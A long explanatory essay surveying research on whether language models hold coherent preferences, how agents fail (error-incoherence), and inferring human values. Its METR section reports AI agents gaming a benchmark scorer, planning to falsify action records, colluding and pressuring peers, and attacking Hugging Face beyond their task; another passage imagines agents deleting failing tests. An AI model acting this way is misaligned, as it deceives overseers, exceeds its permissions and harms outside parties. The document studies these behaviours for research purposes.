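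Expected utility theory also predicts choices between lotteries. In the example, an even chance of the library or no change should have a utility of 1.06, so the model should choose it over the bus shelter slightly more often than not. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities they fitted to lotteries with the averages the theory requires, and found that the gap was smaller in more capable models. They found the same trend when models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates. Across models, the correlation between the size of this gap and the score on a standard knowledge test was −0.68. More capable models therefore tended to come closer to satisfying expected utility theory, but they could still be some way from it.

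One of the most widely alarming results was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, according to its fitted utilities. The calculation assumes that the utility of saving N people is a × ln N + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. A large exchange rate can mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that its choices depend little on the number of people saved (a small a). The bias may still be real, but the choices alone don't show that it is as deliberate as "ten lives for one" suggests.

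Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The preferences therefore carry over to open questions, although the models were still answering questions about their preferences.

### Making one option slightly better

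A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not fit slightly different ones. In June, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with 100 "ladders" in *Incoherent Values?*. Each ladder takes an outcome from the earlier study and varies one feature to produce three worse versions and three better ones. A ladder about press freedom, for instance, might run from total censorship to full legal protection for reporters. The researchers compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times each.

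As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it over any given statement at least as often as before. For example, a model passes this test if it chooses seven increasingly good versions of an outcome 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent of the time. If the fifth rate were 48 per cent, the whole sequence would fail because 48 is lower than the fourth rate, 50. On average, 59.5 per cent of sequences passed across 16 model configurations. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so they could usually tell which was better but did not always treat it as better when comparing it with something else.

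Coherence did not clearly increase with size. With reasoning switched off, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed on 25.3 per cent of sequences, the middle one on 54.1 per cent and the largest on 41.3 per cent. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent, but the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent with reasoning on.

The test is strict because a single fall on any of the six steps fails the sequence. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a fall, only about 61 per cent of sequences would pass. A fall also doesn't have to be a preference cycle. Suppose a model prefers rung 4 to some statement with a mean difference of 1, and the denominator in the formula is also 1. It then chooses the rung 84 per cent of the time. If rung 5 has a mean difference of 1.2 but its utility varies more, so that the denominator is 2, the model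 chooses it only 73 per cent of the time. Both figures fit a utility function with rung 5 above rung 4.

In another respect the test is lenient. A model that chose the comparison statement at every rung would pass, because its success rate would never fall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its average success rate hardly changed from rung to rung. It also had the smallest share of sequences with a statistically significant trend, 58 per cent. Some of its score may therefore come from choices that did not depend on the improvements.

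Still, strictness probably doesn't explain all the failures. Ajayi and colleagues report that the models usually committed firmly to one option in each comparison, but these choices were often inconsistent with one another. The failures also varied by subject. With reasoning off, 68 per cent of sequences about life and species passed, compared with 38 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models learned contradictory views on freedom and religion from texts whose writers disagreed. That would explain the pattern, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

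### Gambles and portfolios

Money makes some axioms easier to test, because an experimenter can state every payoff and probability. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., January 2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The models obeyed the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The researchers then looked more closely at Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with reasoning switched on. The model nearly always chose the option with the higher average payout. It weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities and showed little loss aversion, unlike the people whom prospect theory describes.

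In other ways it was a poor maximiser. It strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown chance. Someone who prefers the known chance whichever of two colours of ball wins can't be assigning probabilities to the colours in the unknown case, because both would have to be below 50 per cent and still add up to 100. The model's selling price for an object was also lower than the price it would pay to buy it, the reverse of the usual human pattern, and it required less compensation for longer waits. A larger version of the model required more.

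Prompts that told the model to act frightened stopped it from gambling and slightly reduced its compliance with the axioms. A utility function measured under one prompt may therefore not fit the same model under another. A model's answer can also contradict the reasoning before it. In one transcript, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

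Buchanan and Foster (July 2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied twelve models without such reasoning. They offered each model investment portfolios described by average return and risk, measured as a standard deviation, and required a one-letter answer. Every model consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

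The models' choices were much less stable when the researchers changed details that should make no difference. When offered two identical portfolios, several models chose the same label almost every time. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this bias in the transitivity test by averaging over both orders. This correction may partly explain why their models did so well without reasoning, while Tak and colleagues found that models without reasoning often break basic axioms.

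Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two also changed how strongly models favoured one of them over the other. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a separate condition from the independence axiom in expected utility theory. On a scale where 1 means no change in the odds, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 15. A change of that size could turn odds of 2 to 1 in favour of one portfolio into 31 to 1 or about 1 to 8.

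The score exaggerates some differences between models, because the same small change in utility shifts the odds much more for a model whose choices are more sensitive to utility. Gemma 4 had the most sensitive choices and the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B had the least sensitive choices and the highest score. Buchanan and Foster point out that such changes usually don't alter the ranking of two portfolios, and that the instability matters mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

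They also fitted a simple utility function to each model:

utility = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Compare a portfolio with a return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 with one that has a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 35. For Qwen3-8B the utilities are about 6.6 and 7.8, so it should take the riskier portfolio. For Ministral 3 they are about 2.7 and −3.6, so it should take the safer one. An investor who left the choice to a model would get a different portfolio depending on which model it was, even though a utility function fits both models reasonably well.

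### Estimating what another person would pay

Some software asks a language model to estimate a customer's preferences from a written description. In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested such estimates in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. The consistency of the estimates shows whether a model can keep track of one utility function on someone else's behalf. Inconsistencies are not evidence about the model's own preferences, because the valuations belong to the person described in the prompt.

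Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $200 for room X and $260 for room Y. If the rooms cost $150 and $180, the traveller gains $50 from X and $80 from Y, so the two offers would be equally good if the price of Y rose by $30. If the model answers $70 when asked directly for this increase, no single set of values fits all its estimates.

Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that one utility function per traveller or tenant fitted all its average answers. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Switching between the two ways of asking clearly reversed which offer a model favoured in 2 to 13 per cent of comparisons,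 depending on the model.

Such errors can occur without a preference cycle. If a model estimates that Y is better than X by $30, Z better than Y by $30, and Z better than X by $100, its ranking is transitive, but the first two figures imply that Z is better than X by only $60. Ford and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, whose valuations also depend on how they are asked. Their result is a reason to distrust the dollar figures, but it doesn't show that a person would be more consistent.

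### Preferences that do not affect effort

If a model wants the outcomes it chooses, one would expect it to work harder for them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in June on seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, which replicated the earlier finding that models choose coherently.

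The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. In the prompt, each task was a competition, and a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each pair of prompts offered one outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better without seeing which outcomes were at stake.

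Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Across seven models and four tasks, the preferred outcome produced a clear improvement in none of the 28 combinations. The models also did no better work when offered a preferred outcome than when offered none.

This was not because the models always did their best or the judges couldn't tell the difference. Entries written with an added instruction about how important it was to do well won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Length may explain some of this, since the instruction made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer entries. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2 per cent.

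The town example shows how a model can pass a transitivity check and still not act on its preferences. The library has a utility of 2.12, the bus shelter 0.84 and no change 0. Suppose extra effort on an essay raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and has a disutility of 0.3 for the writer.

| Prize | Expected gain from extra effort | Cost | What a maximiser does |
|---|---|---|---|
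| Library | 0.2 × 2.12 = 0.42 | 0.3 | Makes the effort |
| Bus shelter | 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.17 | 0.3 | Does not |

A program could follow two rules. When asked to choose between outcomes, it names the one higher on a stored list, and when asked to write an essay for a prize, it writes equally well whatever the prize is. Its choices never form a cycle, and a utility function predicts them perfectly. An experimenter who tested only the choices could not distinguish this program from one that would work harder for outcomes higher on its list.

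A utility maximiser with no preference for saving effort could produce the same null result, since it would do its best for any prize it valued. But then the instruction could not have made it try harder. Perhaps the models did not treat the sponsor's promise as real, or the differences between prizes were too small to justify the effort. Zhou and Ackerman's test with harmful causes is partial evidence that the models did treat the promise as real. Entries that would win funding for something harmful beat entries written for no particular cause only 40.5 per cent of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models therefore responded to at least some prizes. However, training a model not to help with harmful projects could have this effect without the model weighing any outcomes.

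### How the findings fit together

The studies seem to disagree about whether language models have coherent preferences, but each measured something different.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether one ranking fits choices between varied outcomes | A good fit, improving with scale |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether improving an outcome ever makes a model choose it less often | Success rates never fell in about 60 per cent of sequences |
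| Tak and colleagues | Whether choices obey the axioms, and how models handle risk | More compliance with reasoning, but some persistent anomalies |
| Buchanan and Foster | Whether choices between portfolios are transitive and ignore irrelevant features | High transitivity, but strong effects of labels and added options |
| Ford and colleagues | Whether estimates of a person's valuations fit one set of dollar values | Rejected for all six models |
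| Zhou and Ackerman | Whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers | No detectable effect |

A model can have very few cycles among varied outcomes and still fail the ladder test. Three outcomes chosen at random from a list of 500 will usually differ a lot in utility, so small fluctuations seldom reverse a choice. Neighbouring rungs of a ladder are close together by design, so reversals are more likely. Similarly, averaging over both orders of the options can reveal a stable ranking even when the model's individual answers are biased towards one label.

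Utilities fitted to a language model's choices should predict new choices well when the options are far apart in utility and the question resembles those used to fit them. They are less reliable when the options are close in utility, because the wording, the order of the options or an extra option can then affect the answer. Similarly, in the Allais gambles, expected utility theory predicts some sets of human choices much better than others.

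It matters more for deciding whether a model has goals. In the terms the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for people, these experiments support the modest claim that models often choose as if they had utilities. They give little support to the bolder claim that something like a desire produces the choices and would also motivate other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple probe could predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. But as with the decoded maps of the grids, finding information inside a network doesn't show what the network uses it for.

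Preferences that don't increase effort could still matter in practice. In earlier work that Zhou and Ackerman discuss, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice and refusing a request are both choices. If a company uses a model to decide which charity receives a grant, the model's bias could affect the result even if it wouldn't write a better essay for the charity it prefers.

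## How AI agents fail in tests and in use

Asking a model to choose between outcomes reveals little about how it behaves when a long task goes wrong. An AI system that was close to the ideal agent but had the wrong goal would make mistakes that consistently served that goal. If the system had no stable goal, its mistakes would have no common purpose, and the harm it did would look more like an industrial accident than the result of a plan.

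Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of mistake language models tend to make. The hot mess theory motivated the study. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, one of the team, had proposed in 2023 that entities behave less coherently as they become more intelligent.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a model attempts the same task many times. Its bias is the distance between its average result and the correct one, and its variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around that average. With squared errors,

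error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

The share of error due to variance is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its average result is correct and all its error is scatter. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model repeatedly, so the variance they measured comes from randomness in how the model generates its answer and, for some tasks, from changes to the examples in the prompt.

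For instance, two models each make ten attempts at a programming task, and ten tests check every attempt. Each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each model fails 20 of its 100 checks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | The same two tests in every attempt | Each test in two attempts out of ten |
| Error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bias² | (2 × 1² + 8 × 0²) / 10 = 0.2 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
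| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

Suppose the developers improve Model B until it fails each test only once in ten attempts. Its error falls to 0.1 and its bias² to 0.01, so its error-incoherence rises to 90 per cent. A model that fails every test with the same probability p has an error-incoherence of 1 − p. A model whose failures are evenly spread across tests will therefore score as more incoherent when it fails less often.

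### Longer attempts

Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They also tested models on very hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, their main formula used logarithms of probabilities, but squared errors gave similar results. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and able to reason in writing before answering. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

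The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took, and found that error-incoherence rose with both. They report this for every task and every leading model. But for the multiple-choice safety questions, they plotted only the sets with a noticeable trend, so those plots can't show how general the trend is.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. For example, a model might have firm misconceptions about easy questions but guess at hard ones. A higher failure rate alone would not explain the result, since in Model B's case more failures mean lower error-incoherence. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher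 error-incoherence.

This is a good control, but it doesn't rule out every explanation based on the questions. A short argument may support only one or two of the four options, whereas a long one can make a case for any of them, so longer attempts would scatter more whatever system produced them. A model that happens to become unsure may also both think for longer and answer less predictably. Telling the models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone doesn't cause the scatter. The trend is still useful to anyone who relies on these models, since a long attempt is a sign that the next one may turn out differently.

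Averaging several attempts, called ensembling, reduces variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the model's probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from statistical theory, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a model's bias² is 0.04 and its variance 0.16, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent, and averaging 16 cuts the error-incoherence to 20 per cent. Ensembling works for exam questions but seldom for actions, because an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email, with the alternatives.

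### Larger models

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence also fell on the easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions.

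The study also assumes that every official answer is correct. If some are wrong, a strong model that reliably gives the true answer will count as consistently wrong, which could explain part of the fall on easy questions.

According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this technically true but selective, because in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. This criticism seems fair. On MMLU, for example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest.

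The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with model size in a toy problem. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple program that moves downhill in fixed-length steps to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias measured how far the average finishing point was from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how scattered the finishing points were. Both were lower in larger networks, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

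This experiment is weak evidence about misaligned agents. As the critical post points out, the small networks had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. The variance also has a different meaning here. It refers to the scatter between different starting points, because the networks' outputs involved no randomness and a network that started twice from the same point would fail in exactly the same way.

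Sohl-Dickstein's original evidence, which Hägele and colleagues report again, was a survey of 14 people. Four participants listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five participants ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. One person both listed and ranked entities, but nobody did both rankings. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other.

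The participants agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, partly because the question about coherence combined two things. It asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A person can seem less coherent than a sea anemone on the first point just because people can think of many more things a person might want.

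### Scattered results and steady goals

The main objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is that error-incoherence isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. A model that almost never makes a mistake can have an error-incoherence close to 100 per cent if its few mistakes are scattered. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, which counts as perfectly coherent.

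Scattered results are also compatible with a steady goal. The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents sometimes goes left and sometimes right because the cheese moves. An AI agent that aims for a passing grade might delete a failing test in one attempt and write a fake result in the next. A consistent error also doesn't have to come from a goal. A model that has learned a false claim about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time without having a goal. An agent that concealed its goal might answer every test question correctly, and its bias on the test would then be zero.

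Variance also combines failures with different causes. Suppose a coding agent deletes an important database in a third of its attempts at a long job. It may have forgotten a warning the user gave it hours earlier, never opened a file that contained a warning, or considered a warning and gone ahead anyway. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by repeating the warning just before the deletion, or by prompting the agent to look for hazards first. An agent that still deletes the database with the warning in front of it probably has the wrong priorities, which is much closer to what alignment theorists fear than forgetfulness is.

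A member of the research team replied to the critical post, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and mentioned two kinds of coherence that the study did not examine: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

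The later version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. They also acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

The later version still concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures probably won't correspond to pursuing any stable goal. The experiments don't support this, because none tested whether a goal produced the scattered answers.

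Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that developers shouldn't expect to produce a system that optimises one fixed quantity without considerable effort, because such systems are vanishingly rare among all those that change over time. In a reply included in the critical post, Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. AI companies are also making a considerable effort to build systems that work reliably towards a goal over long periods.

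Another comment on the post distinguishes two meanings of coherence. One is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, and the other is how much activity the system can organise towards a given end. Google's parts probably work together less well now than when it had ten employees, but it can organise far more activity. The survey's participants may well have been judging how well the parts work together. How much damage a misaligned system could do depends more on how much it can organise, so a hot mess could still be dangerous.

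The paper identifies one situation in which consistent failures might return. It divides bias into two gaps, the first between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second between that objective and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it would come to dominate where developers have specified the objective badly, because greater capability would shrink both the variance and the first gap.

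### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in software to retrieve data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

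METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were trying to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

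Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they shared the aim of passing anyway. Within hours they could produce the flag for any task. As METR understands it, they could have passed by submitting these flags. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate, including ways to falsify the record of their actions.

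The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, which was the most common motive in their own reasoning, according to a short summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). Others were looking for solutions to their own tasks, or for credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

The agents divided up the work. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The agents used labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but conflicts still occurred. Some ran experiments that might ruin their own attempt but would give the others information. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for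 others with little of their budget left and sometimes pressured them. One recruiter told an agent that the agent had no score to lose because it had already seen a forbidden flag, and that hundreds of others stood to gain.

METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time. But the group found no general way to fool the scorer during the week under investigation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the shared research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

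This case shows that agents built from language models can pursue an unwanted aim for days, through many changes of plan. The usual model of an agent, with a goal and a world model, explains even their strangest decision, which was to hold back a flag that would have worked. An agent that wants to pass has a good reason to do this if it wrongly believes that the scorer checks transcripts. The aim was close to what the benchmark rewarded, so the case fits Hägele and colleagues' worry about badly specified objectives better than the older fear of a goal unrelated to anything the developers asked for.

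We can't tell from one case how often agents fail like this, and error-incoherence would be a poor way to find out. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, so that the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them. If we count joining the attack as a failure and treat each agent as a separate attempt at the same task, the formula 1 − p gives an error-incoherence of 96.5 per cent. The calculation is crude because the agents had different tasks and influenced one another. But it shows that the measure would classify a rare failure as incoherent even if every agent involved was working towards the same end.

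The evidence about the agents' aims is also limited. METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, and it describes these systems as often unreliable. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives an agent, although here it matched what the agents did. A better test would be to tell some agents that nobody checks the transcripts and see whether they lose interest in Hugging Face, just as the mouse stops adapting to the ice once it gets cheese wherever it goes. METR could not run such a test on the internal OpenAI model behind most of the activity because it had no access to the model. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so the report does not show whether the model would aim for passing scores in other settings.

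It is also unclear whether to describe the attackers as 700 agents or as one. MacDermott lists when a group forms an agent among the problems for a descriptive theory. This group had a common aim and a division of labour, but also rival coordinators and internal conflicts. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to sacrifice its attempt for the others, even if it thought the attempt was already lost. The agents that did make this sacrifice may have valued the group's success, or they may just have been doing what another agent asked, as one might expect of models trained to follow instructions.

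## Inferring what people want from what they do

METR's investigators inferred the goals of a group of AI agents from what the agents did and wrote. An AI system meant to help people has to infer their values in the same way, since nobody can write down everything people value. It might watch someone cook or ask which of two answers they prefer. Either way, it observes only behaviour, so to learn about values it must assume something about how they lead to behaviour. A system that assumes people always do what is best for them will conclude that a smoker who has tried to quit six times wants to smoke.

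Any such assumption is a simple descriptive theory of human agency. This is why Wentworth, in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, considers describing existing agents more directly relevant to pointing an AI system at human values than designing ideal ones.

### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns behaviour that produces a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) explain that researchers often prefer this to copying the behaviour directly because a system that has inferred the goal might achieve it better than the person does, or in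 a place the person has never been.

Early methods assumed that the person's behaviour was the best possible, or close to it. Many later ones assume Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, under which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often. The probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × U) over all the options),

where U is expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best.

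Suppose Priya's canteen offers a doughnut, which has a utility of 2 for her, and an apple, which has a utility of 1. If β is 1, she takes the doughnut with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent. If β is 3, she takes it 95 per cent of the time.

An observer can also use the formula in reverse. If Priya takes the doughnut on 73 days out of 100, β times the difference in utility must be about 1. The observer can't separate the two factors, because a difference of 1 with a β of 1 fits as well as a difference of 10 with a β of 0.1, but the doughnut ranks higher either way. Her occasional apples show that her preference for doughnuts is mild. If she had taken the doughnut every day, the observer would know only that she preferred it.

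AI companies use the same model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a program called a reward model to assign utilities that fit these comparisons. The developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Priya may take the doughnut every day because it is next to the till, and regret it every afternoon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will become more confident each day that she prefers doughnuts.

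### Opposite values with identical behaviour

The formula also fits a Priya who prefers the apple but tends to choose whatever she values less. If the apple has a utility of 2, the doughnut has a utility of 1, and β is −1, she still takes the doughnut 73 per cent of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that nothing in her behaviour can rule this out.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. To rule out a lack of data as the source of the difficulty, they assume that the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. It only has to find the planner and the reward function, but at least four kinds of pair fit the person's behaviour.

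| Planner | Reward function | Why the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly rational, with human biases | R, what the person really values | This is the pair we want the machine to find |
| The reverse of that planner, which treats every reward as a penalty | −R | The two reversals cancel out |
| Indifferent, producing the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The behaviour is built into the planner |
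| Greedy, always taking the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person counts as perfectly rational, like Shah's twitching robot |

The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it fits any reward function. A machine that settled on −R would do great harm, because it would try to bring about whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

Caution offers limited protection. Suppose the machine knows that Priya gives one drink a reward of 1 and the other −1, but not which is which. If it guesses wrong, she gets 2 less reward than she would have from the right drink. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, half of the worst case. Tom Everitt and others proved that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible.

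When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a hypothesis, as Hutter does for AIXI's environments, and argue that preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't help us infer what people want.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the person's behaviour, so a program that produces the behaviour need be only slightly longer than one that describes the pair.
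2. A few more short instructions turn the behaviour into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair. For the indifferent planner, for example, the instruction is to output this behaviour whatever the reward.
3. These two pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair, whatever that is.
4. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed planner with −R is about as simple as the original planner with R.

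Two pairs that are "about as simple" as each other may still differ by several bits, and a preference for simplicity could then strongly favour one of them. With AIXI's weights, ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less probable. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and no later observation could correct a bad choice. AIXI has the same problem with its choice of reference machine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some contrived languages, such as one that encodes the right pair as a single 0.

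They also conjecture that the pair we want is much more complex than the simplest one, because it has to include a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner with human biases has to reproduce the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais gambles, their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

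This conjecture is less certain than the rest. If people have values and some process that acts on them, the shortest program for their behaviour might work by applying that process to those values. The pair we want would then be among the simplest too. But it would only be about as simple as its rivals, including the reversed pair, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. Asking Priya whether she regrets the doughnut doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour, and believing it over her purchases is itself a normative assumption. That assumption isn't always safe,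 because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Assumptions about mistakes

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. Someone who drives the usual route without checking for a faster one may be saving effort. A machine that assumes this can infer a goal from a plan that failed, and can give more weight to decisions made slowly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail. It would presumably rule out the reversed planner, since working to get what one hates is a poor use of limited effort.

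Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that explaining biases as good adaptations to an ancestral environment assumes that people have the same goals as evolution, which they don't. That objection is weaker if efficiency is measured against the person's own goals. Resource rationality is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, so it supports their conclusion even if it solves their problem.

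*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what a machine can infer from watching someone who doesn't yet know what is best for her, such as a newcomer trying the restaurants in a city. Suppose the machine assumes only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. It can then work out her favourite option in each situation, but in general it can learn nothing about how she ranks the rest.

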